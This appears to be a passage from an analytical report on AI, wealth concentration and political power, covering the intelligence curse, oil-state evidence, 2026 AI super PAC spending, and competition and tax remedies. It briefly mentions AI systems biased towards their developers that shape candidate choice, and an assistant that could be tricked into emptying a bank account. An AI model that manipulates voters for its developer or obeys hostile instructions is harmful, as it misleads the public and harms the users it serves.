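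## Does it matter who holds the wealth if everyone is well off?

Suppose the largest fortunes keep growing, as Trammell and Patel predict, but AI also makes everyone comfortable. Some philosophers would say this harms no one, however rich the richest family became. Others think that people who depend on someone else's goodwill have lost something important, even if that goodwill lasts forever.

### Enough for everyone

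In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. A society in which nearly everyone has $200,000 a year and one family has $1 trillion is far more unequal than one in which everyone has $100,000 a year, but nobody in it is poorer. If its government destroyed the trillion, the society would become more equal, but no one would gain. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

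On this view, large fortunes aren't a harm, so a rule that delayed cheap medicine to shrink the largest ones would hurt people for no benefit.

In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal agrees that it is important for people to have enough, but argues that inequality among people who have enough can also matter. If a government found a spare $1 billion when everyone already had enough, giving it all to the richest family would still seem unfair.

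What counts as enough can also depend on what other people have. A household whose income doubles may still be priced out of its home on the coast if the richest households become a hundred times richer and want to live there too.

Frankfurt accepted that great wealth could buy undue political influence. Someone who holds the sufficiency view can therefore oppose rule by the rich without opposing large fortunes in themselves. Much of the disagreement is about whether wealth leads to power.

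### Living on someone else's goodwill

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is not free at all, because the master could interfere at any moment without answering to anyone. He calls this domination. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes with you, the slave would be free for as long as the master left them alone.

Imagine two people who each receive $100,000 a year. One has a legal right to the money, which a court would enforce and only an elected parliament could change. The other gets it from an AI company that may stop paying whenever it likes. They can buy the same things, but the second person risks losing their income if they criticise the company.

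Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that somebody could always interfere with you, if only by persuading enough of your neighbours to join in, so what matters is how likely interference is. Even by that standard, the second person faces a high risk. If the company has a 2% chance of stopping payments each year, the chance that it will stop within 40 years is 55%.

Workers also depend on their employers, who can fire them, but they can often find another employer, and they can strike together. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that labour is valuable and that nobody can seize it from its owner. People who live on handouts "at the whim of the state" have nothing similar to withhold. She objects to payments that recipients could not defend if the payer changed its mind, so a well-protected public income would partly meet her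 objection.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI would take away people's means of defending their incomes. They say states and companies invest in people today because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power through votes or revolt.

Suppose a government spends $120,000 on a child's schooling, which raises her pay by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $240,000, ignoring interest, so even a selfish government would pay for the schooling. For similar reasons, technology companies have offered programmers large salaries, free meals and a laundry service.

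Now suppose AI can do her work for less than it costs to feed her. Companies have no reason to hire her, and schooling no longer raises her pay, so the treasury loses the whole $120,000. The government's revenue comes from AI companies and their business customers, which want power stations and data centres rather than schools. If it taxes them heavily to give everyone an income, it may fall behind countries that don't. She has nothing to bargain with and ends up relying on charity.

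Drago and Laine argue that companies might not need ordinary people as customers. AI developers, energy companies, landowners and governments could trade with one another and produce what their owners want, which might be control of territory or a colony on Mars.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from economic power to political power. Retired people do little taxable work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care because they vote and because workers expect to retire one day. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, made a similar point about the unemployed. Hadshar replied that belief in universal suffrage is not secure, since only a minority of the world's people live in democracies and AI could quickly change what people believe. Pensioners have also always lived alongside workers whose taxes paid for them, and no country has yet tried democracy without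 workers.

### Evidence from oil states

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil, which can also give a government income that doesn't depend on productive citizens. Political scientists call a country that relies on such income a rentier state, and they have debated for decades whether oil makes countries less democratic.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for a say in government, that oil money pays for police and soldiers, and that oil wealth does little to move people into the education and skilled jobs that help them organise.

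Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that comparisons between countries can mislead, since Saudi Arabia, for example, may differ from Denmark for reasons much older than its oil industry. They instead followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect over the long run, and if anything, resource income was associated with more democracy.

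Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined that analysis in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that the curse appeared only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. When governments took control of the industry, the money reached the rulers and helped autocrats stay in power.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger from AI depends on how much of the government's revenue comes from AI. Taxing AI heavily would protect people's incomes but also make the state more like an oil state. Rich countries are a long way from that today. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes of every kind supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

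Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its democracy is healthy. But it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided this decline. This finding is encouraging for countries that are democratic now.

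Hadshar suggests a less comforting explanation, that Norway depends less on oil. She puts oil's share of revenue at roughly 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. We can't tell from Norway alone which explanation is right, because it has both strong institutions and a moderate oil share. If AI supplied nearly all public revenue, even Norway would face a degree of dependence it hasn't experienced.

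Oil money doesn't always leave people poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

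Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. By the standard that everyone should have enough, Omanis did very well, but they owed this to a sultan they could not vote out and to his fear of them. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to let future rulers stop worrying about revolt.

### How contented voters could lose control

Hadshar doubts that a country like the United States would abolish the vote. In the scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards their developers. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few people decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public reads.

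The handouts alone would not be enough to keep voters' support. A rival could promise the same money along with public control of the AI companies, and voters would lose nothing by choosing that candidate. The scenario works only if such rivals can't get nominated, or if voters never hear a convincing case for them. Control over information therefore matters more than the money. Keeping that case from voters would be harder if they could get advice from several competing AI systems, including open-weight ones.

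Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours, 2025) describes other ways that economic power could become political power. Governments could lose their financial reason to serve voters, as in the intelligence curse. A company could also become so rich that no government could enforce a decision against it. No company today earns 1% of world output. Starting from 1%, a company that grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3% would need about 40 years to reach 99%. It would have to keep its lead throughout, and governments would have to not intervene.

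Hadshar also accepts that power may stay dispersed without special effort. Voters, the media and most of today's powerful people would lose from extreme concentration, and they would resist it if they could see it coming. AI might also help by making government more transparent or direct democracy more practical. But Hadshar worries that events could move too fast for people to understand them, or that those gaining power would hide what they were doing.

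### The Medici circle

Wealth can also buy political influence without any automation. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, calls this danger a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. A firm with market power has more to fear from the government than a small competitor does, and more means of influencing it. If it wins favourable rules, those rules protect its market power, and the profits pay for more influence. The English East India Company received a 15-year monopoly in 1600. It used loans to the government, lobbying and bribes to keep its monopoly of the tea trade until 1833.

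Firms spend surprisingly little on politics. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or $1 for every $5,000 of its revenue. Zingales suggests that firms may not need to spend more because the public is badly organised. Suppose a rule would move $5 billion a year from one company to its 100 million customers. The company would lose the full $5 billion, but each customer would gain only $50 a year and so would have little reason to study the rule.

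A firm can also influence officials through the prospect of a job, which donation records don't show. In 1999 Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, worked to win Democratic support for a law that let Citigroup keep its new insurance business. Rubin left office that July and joined Citigroup in October for $15 million a year. The timing doesn't prove a bargain, but an official who hoped for such a job would have a reason to favor the firm even without a bribe.

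For this reason Zingales thinks government decisions are a better measure of influence than company spending. One of his examples is that the Federal Trade Commission dropped its case against Google even though its staff had concluded that the company unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search. Google employees and associates visited the White House 427 times between early 2009 and October 2015. Any protection Google had did not last, because in 2024 a federal court found in a separate case that it had illegally maintained its search monopoly.

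Elections, independent courts, a free press and limits on campaign money can interrupt the circle in which wealth buys political power and political power brings more wealth. American reformers did this in the early 20th century, when Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates and strengthened antitrust law. Zingales thinks the United States still does relatively well by historical and international standards. He also wants firms to keep some political voice, because a state that nobody can resist may abuse its power.

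### What political money bought in 2026

The 2026 midterms tested whether AI money could buy political influence in the United States. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

The industry was divided. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned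 on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

This fits Zingales's view that competition weakens companies' political influence because rivals work against each other. A single dominant AI company would have no rival to fund an opposing group like Public First.

The industry mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most they spent on one of these races was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost by about four points to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

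The local votes on data centres went even worse for the industry. There were 41 measures in 10 states, and voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of them. Some towns there banned data centres outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Voters worried about electricity and water supplies, noise and land use.

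These results are good evidence that voters can still defeat a rich industry on an issue that visibly affects where they live. They also complicate the claim that people's leverage comes from their labour. The towns used their control over land and permits rather than strikes, and a fully automated economy would still need land and permits. But a developer can build in the next county, a state could overrule its towns, and some of the votes in Illinois were only advisory.

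California's vote on taxing billionaires suggests that it does matter who holds the wealth. Voters rejected Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on most of a billionaire's wealth. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone spent $102 million, more than all the AI super PACs spent on Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it*).

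Campaign spending may not have decided the tax's defeat. Kaplow (2026) reports in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* that the tax split the party and that opponents warned it would drive the wealthy out of the state. The companion measure, Proposition 42, is closer to what Zingales fears, because it could block future taxes on income and assets, which would protect large fortunes long after the campaign. Hong (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* that it passed, although Stanciuc, writing the same day, described it only as leading.

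The cryptocurrency industry pioneered this kind of super PAC and has a longer record with it. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million the industry spent in competitive primaries backed winners. In competitive general elections, its main super PAC, Fairshake, lost three races out of four. Its largest loss was in Ohio, where the industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. If money has more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote, that would support Hadshar's concern about who chooses the candidates. But the industry may instead have picked stronger candidates in the primaries.

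These groups can lose races and still have influence. But White argues that much of their leverage comes from politicians' fear of them, and that the defeats have weakened that leverage. For AI, a better measure of influence than election results would be whether the new Congress passes the national standard that Leading the Future wants.

### How much automation the argument needs

The Medici circle doesn't depend on automation, and there are clear historical examples of it. It is less certain how far AI companies have started such a circle. Hadshar's scenario is plausible but untested, and it requires both that most people depend on public payments and that candidates and information are heavily controlled. The intelligence curse, in its full form, requires machines to do almost everything.

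Suppose labour's share of income falls from 55% to 30% and the government taxes wages and profits at the same rate. Wages would still supply 30% of the revenue from those taxes, which a government would hardly want to lose. Workers' power to strike could last even longer. If AI does 90% of the tasks in an economy and people do the rest, production still stops if those people strike. A few thousand electricians might have more leverage than a million office workers do now, though they might use it mainly to raise their own pay.

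Most people in a democracy with an AI industry would keep some leverage over those who pay them until machines can also do the last tasks that still need people, including those of soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order.

People outside the countries that hold the wealth might not be well off. A farmer in Malawi has no vote in the United States and can't strike against an American AI company, so any share the farmer receives would depend on foreign goodwill from the start. Hadshar points out that rich countries already give very little of their wealth to poor ones, and worries that wealth could be redistributed within rich countries while people elsewhere starve.

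## Which competition rules could keep AI markets open, and how does each work?

Competition rules make it harder for an AI company to become powerful, while elections and courts can limit what an already powerful company does with its money. The table lists six kinds of competition rules, from lightest to heaviest.

| Rule | Where it mainly applies | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Review of mergers and partnerships | Any layer, when control of a firm changes | Who controls a firm |
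| Portability and interoperability | Cloud computing, phones, personal agents | The cost of switching |
| Equal terms for rivals | Chips, cloud computing, sometimes models | The price and quality that rivals get |
| Separation | Firms active in several layers | What a firm may own |
| Price regulation | Layers without effective competition | The price itself |
| Public service | Cloud computing or models | The number of suppliers |

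Narechania and Sitaraman have the most ambitious programme, favouring utility-style rules and a public option. Goldstein and Salib would leave the model market alone for now. Korinek and Vipra are somewhere in between, favouring early measures against excessive concentration, partly to check the power of whoever controls the most capable systems.

### A cloud company that competes with its customers

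Suppose a cloud company rents computing to model developers and also sells its own model. The computing needed to serve one customer for a month costs the company $50, including a normal return on the chips, and it charges a rival developer $80 for the same computing. Each firm has $10 in other costs per customer, so the rival has to charge at least $90 to cover its costs.

Another cloud company would charge the rival $65 per customer each month, but moving there would cost $360 million. If the first company charged $80, a rival with a million customers would save $15 million a month by moving and would need two years to recover the expense. If the rival's investors will wait no longer than that, $80 is the most the first company can charge without losing the rival's business.

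When both models sell for $90, the cloud company earns $30 per customer whichever model the customer picks, so it seems to have no reason to get rid of the rival. Some antitrust scholars generalize this, arguing that a firm with power over an input can already collect all the available profit from that input. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the theory has exceptions.

One exception is a firm that gives up profit now to remove a competitor. Say the company sells its own model for $85 for a year. The rival loses $5 per customer each month, cannot raise the money to move, and closes. The company has given up at most $60 per customer. It then raises its price to $100 and earns $40 a month per customer instead of $30, so it recovers the lost profit within six months. Goldstein and Salib estimate that followers match the best model after about six months, so the plan may fail if those followers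 can find computing elsewhere.

### Review of mergers and partnerships

A competition authority can block a merger or attach conditions to it. In the example, the authority could have intervened if the cloud company had bought its model business, but not if the company had developed the model itself.

The authority would ask whether the merged firm would gain by refusing to sell computing to the rival. Refusal would cost the firm $30 for each of the rival's customers and earn it $40 for each one who switched to its own model at the new price of $100. Leaving aside its existing customers, the firm would profit from refusing if more than three quarters of the rival's customers switched. The authority therefore needs the firms' profit margins and a forecast of where customers would go. Such forecasts can be nearly impossible in a new industry. Alphabet, for example, bought DeepMind in 2014,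 long before anyone was selling language models.

Companies can also avoid review by forming a partnership instead of merging. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent about 15 months examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared the deal in September 2024.

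The US Federal Trade Commission examined the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry led to a staff report in January 2025 rather than a lawsuit. The staff found that some deals required the AI developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law-journal article, proposes limits on supplier deals and more scrutiny of vertical mergers, in which a firm buys a supplier or a customer.

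Goldstein and Salib are less worried about partnerships. They argue that start-up funding normally comes from earlier successes, and that Microsoft and OpenAI have clashed as often as they have cooperated.

Narechania and Sitaraman describe a "kill zone" around dominant firms, where investors hesitate to fund a start-up because the dominant firm may copy or buy it before it becomes valuable. Strict merger rules could reduce early buyouts, but they could also discourage investors, since many start-ups repay their backers by selling to a larger company.

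### Data portability and interoperability

Portability lets customers take their data to another supplier, and interoperability lets products from different companies work together. If a rule halved the rival's moving cost to $180 million, the rival could recover it in a year. To keep the rival as a customer, the cloud company would have to cut its price from $80 to $72.50. The regulator would need enough technical knowledge to tell whether data and software can move in practice, but it would not need to set any price.

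Narechania and Sitaraman list four things that make it hard for cloud customers to switch providers: incompatible systems, the need for staff who understand each system, contracts lasting several years, and fees for taking data out. The EU's Data Act bans switching fees from January 2027. But moving the application itself is still the hard part, according to GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026).

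The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further by placing standing duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses rely on to reach their customers. The Act covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but has no separate category for AI models. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers and gave them six months to comply. It found that both had led the market for nearly two decades and that proprietary technology made it hard for businesses to leave, according to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

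Cloud companies had escaped the Act until then because its usual test requires 45 million monthly users in the EU, and their customers are mostly businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission can also designate a firm after an investigation, as it did here. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that two of the Act's duties clearly suit cloud computing. Gatekeepers must let customers switch between software services on their clouds, and they must provide continuous, real-time data portability. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

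Few of the Act's other duties fit the cloud so well, and the Commission is still investigating separately whether the Act suits the industry. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to appeal and that Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud. Google has about 14% of the world cloud market, compared with 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure.

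The DMA already affects AI on phones. A July 2026 order requires Google to share 11 Android features with rival AI services free of charge, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice and let it act inside other apps. Google warns that such deep access for outside apps would bypass security protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The risk is real, since someone could trick an assistant with access to a banking app into emptying an account. But Google also profits from keeping rivals out, so a regulator should check whether Google's own assistant meets the security standard it wants for others. Google brought a court action against the Commission in September, according to Digital Policy Alert.

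The Commission also ordered Google to share anonymised search data with rivals. In September 2025, an American court in the search monopoly case had required Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and banned exclusive contracts for Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. Both sides appealed in early 2026. Search data is also useful for building AI, and Narechania and Sitaraman note that Microsoft threatened to cut off search companies that used its data to train their own models.

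The UK lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) write rules for individual firms that have "strategic market status". The CMA gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. The designation covers Google's AI-written search answers but not its Gemini assistant. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry recommended that the authority consider giving AWS and Microsoft the same status in cloud computing.

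A company can obey rules like these and still discourage switching by showing alarming warnings, slowing the connection, or giving new features to its own products first.

### Equal terms for rivals

Railways and telephone companies have long had to serve their customers without unfair discrimination. The Open Markets Institute wants to apply the same principle to AI, and *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* calls its version "compute neutrality".

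The simplest rule would make the cloud company charge its own model business the same $80 it charges the rival, but this would change very little. For each customer, the model business would pay $80 for computing and $10 for everything else, sell at $85, and report a $5 loss, while the cloud business would report a $30 profit. The company would still earn $25 per customer overall, and the rival would still close.

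A better rule forbids the company to sell its own model for less than the price it charges for computing plus an efficient competitor's other costs. In this example, that minimum is $90. The company could comply by raising the price of its model to $90 or by cutting the price of computing to $75. Only cutting the price of computing helps customers straight away. The regulator would need to know what it costs to run a model and how to divide any costs that the model shares with the rest of the company.

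Lawyers call the company's tactic a margin squeeze, and its legality depends on where it happens. EU courts treat a margin squeeze as an abuse in itself, but only if the firm is dominant, which would be hard to show for a company with 28% of the market. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a firm with no duty to supply its rivals does not break antitrust law by squeezing their margins, unless its retail price is predatory. The DMA's duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory terms would not apply either, because it covers app stores, search engines and social networks but not cloud computing.

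Unequal quality is harder to detect than unequal prices. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 2023 report that Nvidia preferred not to allocate many scarce chips to companies trying to compete with it. A cloud company could likewise make rivals wait longest for new chips. To prove such discrimination, a regulator would need records of who ordered what, when it arrived, and how well it worked.

Equal-access duties could also apply to models, which would address the OECD's worry about selective access to the most capable ones. These duties would need exceptions, because a developer may have good reason to give security firms access to a model with strong hacking capabilities before anyone else.

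Korinek and Vipra's concerns suggest rules of this kind. In a 2023 draft of their paper, they asked antitrust authorities to prevent a monopoly in models from spreading to the businesses that use them.

### Separation of cloud, model and application businesses

A government can instead require separation, which forbids a cloud company from competing with its customers. In the example, the company would have to sell its model business. It would then earn $30 per customer from either developer and have no reason to treat one worse than the other. The main attraction of separation is that the regulator would no longer need to inspect prices and waiting lists.

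But the cloud company could still charge $80, so customers would pay at least $90, as before. They might pay more, because a separate model company with market power would add its own markup.

Narechania and Sitaraman accept that joint ownership can have technical benefits. For example, engineers can design chips for particular AI tasks, and Nvidia runs supercomputers partly because talented engineers want to work on them. They compare the question to an earlier American dispute over whether cable companies should open their broadband lines to competing internet providers. They think the answer is still uncertain, and note that a company's technical arguments are hard to separate from its financial interests. They suggest an expert regulator with the power to collect technical information.

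Separated companies can also recreate their old incentives through contracts or shareholdings. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI reportedly entitled it to profits of up to 100 times that sum, which gave it a strong interest in OpenAI's success without full ownership. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, but three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned.

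American courts are also reluctant to break companies up. In the search case, the government asked the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the judge refused.

### Price regulation

Regulators of electricity and water companies often set prices so that revenue covers costs plus a fair return:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + r × B

B is the value of the company's equipment and buildings, and r is the rate of return the regulator allows. Suppose the cloud company has $12 billion in equipment and its computing serves 10 million customers. Each year, running costs are $1.44 billion, the equipment loses 30% of its value ($3.6 billion), and the regulator allows a return of 8% ($0.96 billion). The total is $6 billion, or $50 per customer a month. Capping the price of computing at $50 cuts the rival's costs from $90 to $60, and the cloud company can then undercut it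 only by selling its own model at a loss.

The calculation depends heavily on how long the chips last, which the company knows better than the regulator does. If the regulator assumed a six-year life and spread the cost evenly, depreciation would be $2 billion and the cap would be about $37. At that price, the company would probably stop buying chips.

If the cap is too generous, the company can profit from unnecessary spending. If investors would accept a 6% return and the regulator allows 8%, every $1 billion spent on unneeded equipment earns the company $20 million a year more than investors require. The company can also raise a fee that the regulator has not capped, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model.

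Goldstein and Salib think price regulation would be especially harmful for AI models. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and, by August 2025, only $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. A cap that reflected o3's costs would soon have been useless. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a good model, even though leading experts disagree about how to build one. Goldstein and Salib would rather have many companies make large bets, even though most will fail.

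They also warn that regulation tends to outlast the monopoly that justified it. Lorries began to erode the cost advantage of American railways in the 1920s, but Congress did not remove most controls on rail prices until 1980.

These objections are much stronger for models than for cloud computing. An hour on a particular chip is a fairly standard product, so a regulator could define it more easily than a good answer from a model.

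Goldstein and Salib also say that the strong programme contradicts itself, because utility regulation accepts a monopoly while most of the programme's other proposals try to create competition. A government could avoid much of this conflict by regulating one layer of the AI industry as a utility and promoting competition in another. For example, it could cap the price of computing and let model developers compete, much as many countries regulate the price of using the electricity grid and let power stations compete.

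### A public model or computing service

A public service gives customers another supplier. If a public data centre sold computing at its cost of $50, the rival could save $30 million a month by moving there and recover the $360 million in a year. The private cloud company would have to cut its price from $80 to $65 to keep the rival as a customer. This works only if the public data centre has enough room for the rival's million customers. The government would also learn what computing really costs by running the data centre, which would help it enforce the other rules.

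Narechania and Sitaraman see public benefits beyond lower prices. They argue that an AI oligopoly will concentrate on profitable work and may neglect what the public or the armed forces need. They also worry about dependence on a single supplier. If many hospitals used the same faulty model in a pandemic, its mistakes could harm patients at all of them at once.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government could keep up with the leading labs. It would have to compete for scarce chips and for engineers, some of whom Meta reportedly offered $100 million. They expect public money mostly to replace private investment that would have happened anyway. They would support a public lab with a specific goal that companies are unlikely to pursue.

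Their doubts apply less to a public computing service, which would not need to build the world's best model, though it would still need a great many chips. The EU announced a €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories" in 2025, about a twentieth of what the five largest American technology firms invested that year. Public institutions can build useful models on much smaller budgets. For example, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, an open model that was not meant to match the most capable commercial ones.

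Private companies could weaken a public service by buying up chips years in advance or hiring away its staff. They might also win the contract to run it. If the service rented its computing from Amazon, Amazon would keep its profit margin. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* treats nationalised computing as a last resort.

### Should regulators act early or wait?

Most disagreement about these rules is over timing. The US Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020. The court ruled against Google in August 2024 and chose the remedies in September 2025. ChatGPT had come out while the case was under way, and the judge treated new competition from AI as a reason for caution. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025, when the court counted TikTok and YouTube as Meta's competitors and found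 no current monopoly.

Both cases can support waiting. If a lead in AI lasts six months and a lawsuit takes five years, the market will have changed by the time the remedy arrives. Goldstein and Salib also cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from their improvements. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *ICLE Comments to DOJ on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly wants competition law to stay close to precedent and evidence.

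The same delays can also justify acting early. If a company can drive out its rivals in two years, a government that waits for proof and then spends five years in court will act too late to save them. According to Goldstein and Salib, advocates of early action also argue that customers are harmed while the government waits, and that a company will fight regulation harder once it has consolidated its position.

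Suppose early rules would cost $10 billion a year in slower innovation and would prevent a monopoly that would cost the public $200 billion a year. The rules are worth having if the chance of that monopoly is above 5%. If the government could wait and still prevent half the damage later, the chance would have to be above 10%. Goldstein and Salib think the danger of monopoly is small for models. Narechania and Sitaraman think it is larger, and they also look at chips and cloud computing.

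The evidence so far favours acting earlier on cloud computing than on models. Leads in models have lasted months, while AWS and Azure have led their market for nearly two decades and would probably still lead it after a five-year lawsuit. There would be less reason to wait on models if a developer began using AI research to pull steadily further ahead. There is also less reason to wait on mergers, because two companies are much harder to separate once they have combined their staff and technology.

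Some procedures are faster than a lawsuit. The Commission took just under 13 months to designate AWS and Azure, which must comply by June 2027. Italy's competition authority acted even faster. In December 2025, while still investigating Meta, it ordered the company to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. An interim order like this can keep a rival in business until the investigation ends, but the authority has to issue it before hearing all the evidence.

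## Could taxes and public ownership spread the gains with less regulation?

Many competition rules require a regulator to find out what computing costs, or which customer received which chips and when. A government could avoid much of that work by letting AI companies grow as large as they can and taking part of the proceeds for the public through taxes or share ownership.

### Five ways to share the proceeds

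Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital and would tax large inheritances most heavily. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive.

Other proposals would tax AI itself. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested shifting taxes from wages to company profits, capital gains and automated work. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes this as a robot tax. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

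The same document proposed a public wealth fund, which would own shares on behalf of every citizen. Anthropic has also suggested national funds with stakes in AI.

Individual capital accounts would let each person own shares directly. Trump administration officials have discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. A 2025 tax law created these investment accounts for children.

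A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away part of any extreme profit. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed it in 2020. For example, a company could pledge half of any profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion and the company made a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe $400 billion. No company makes anywhere near that much profit today, so the pledge costs nothing to sign. But a company that did might be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

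Altman's 2021 plan combined several of these ideas. Each year, large companies would hand over 2.5% of their value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. A national fund would then distribute the money and shares to every adult. Altman expected American companies and land to be worth about $160 trillion within a decade. The tax would then raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He put the payment at about $13,500, because the tax would lower the value of companies and land. One advantage of a tax paid in shares is that the government can take 2.5% of a private company without working out what the company is worth.

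### The proposals in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger share tax in June 2026. Under the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would give half of their shares to a public fund. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per person if all of it went to direct payments. Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses, so the bill would not reduce regulation.

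*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, argues that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would owe nothing, but if share prices halved, payments to the public would halve too.

Each company would pay the tax only once, but investors would know in advance that a new company would owe it on reaching $200 million in revenue. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1.5 billion. Investors would fund it because the average outcome is $150 million. If the government will take half the shares, the investors' average outcome falls to $75 million, which is less than they put in, so they would not fund it.

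Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect the tax to drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved but kept its American managers or most of its shareholders, though a company founded abroad could avoid the tax. Companies might also challenge the law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

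President Trump has discussed a voluntary version in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June on a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the government. By July nobody had published any details.

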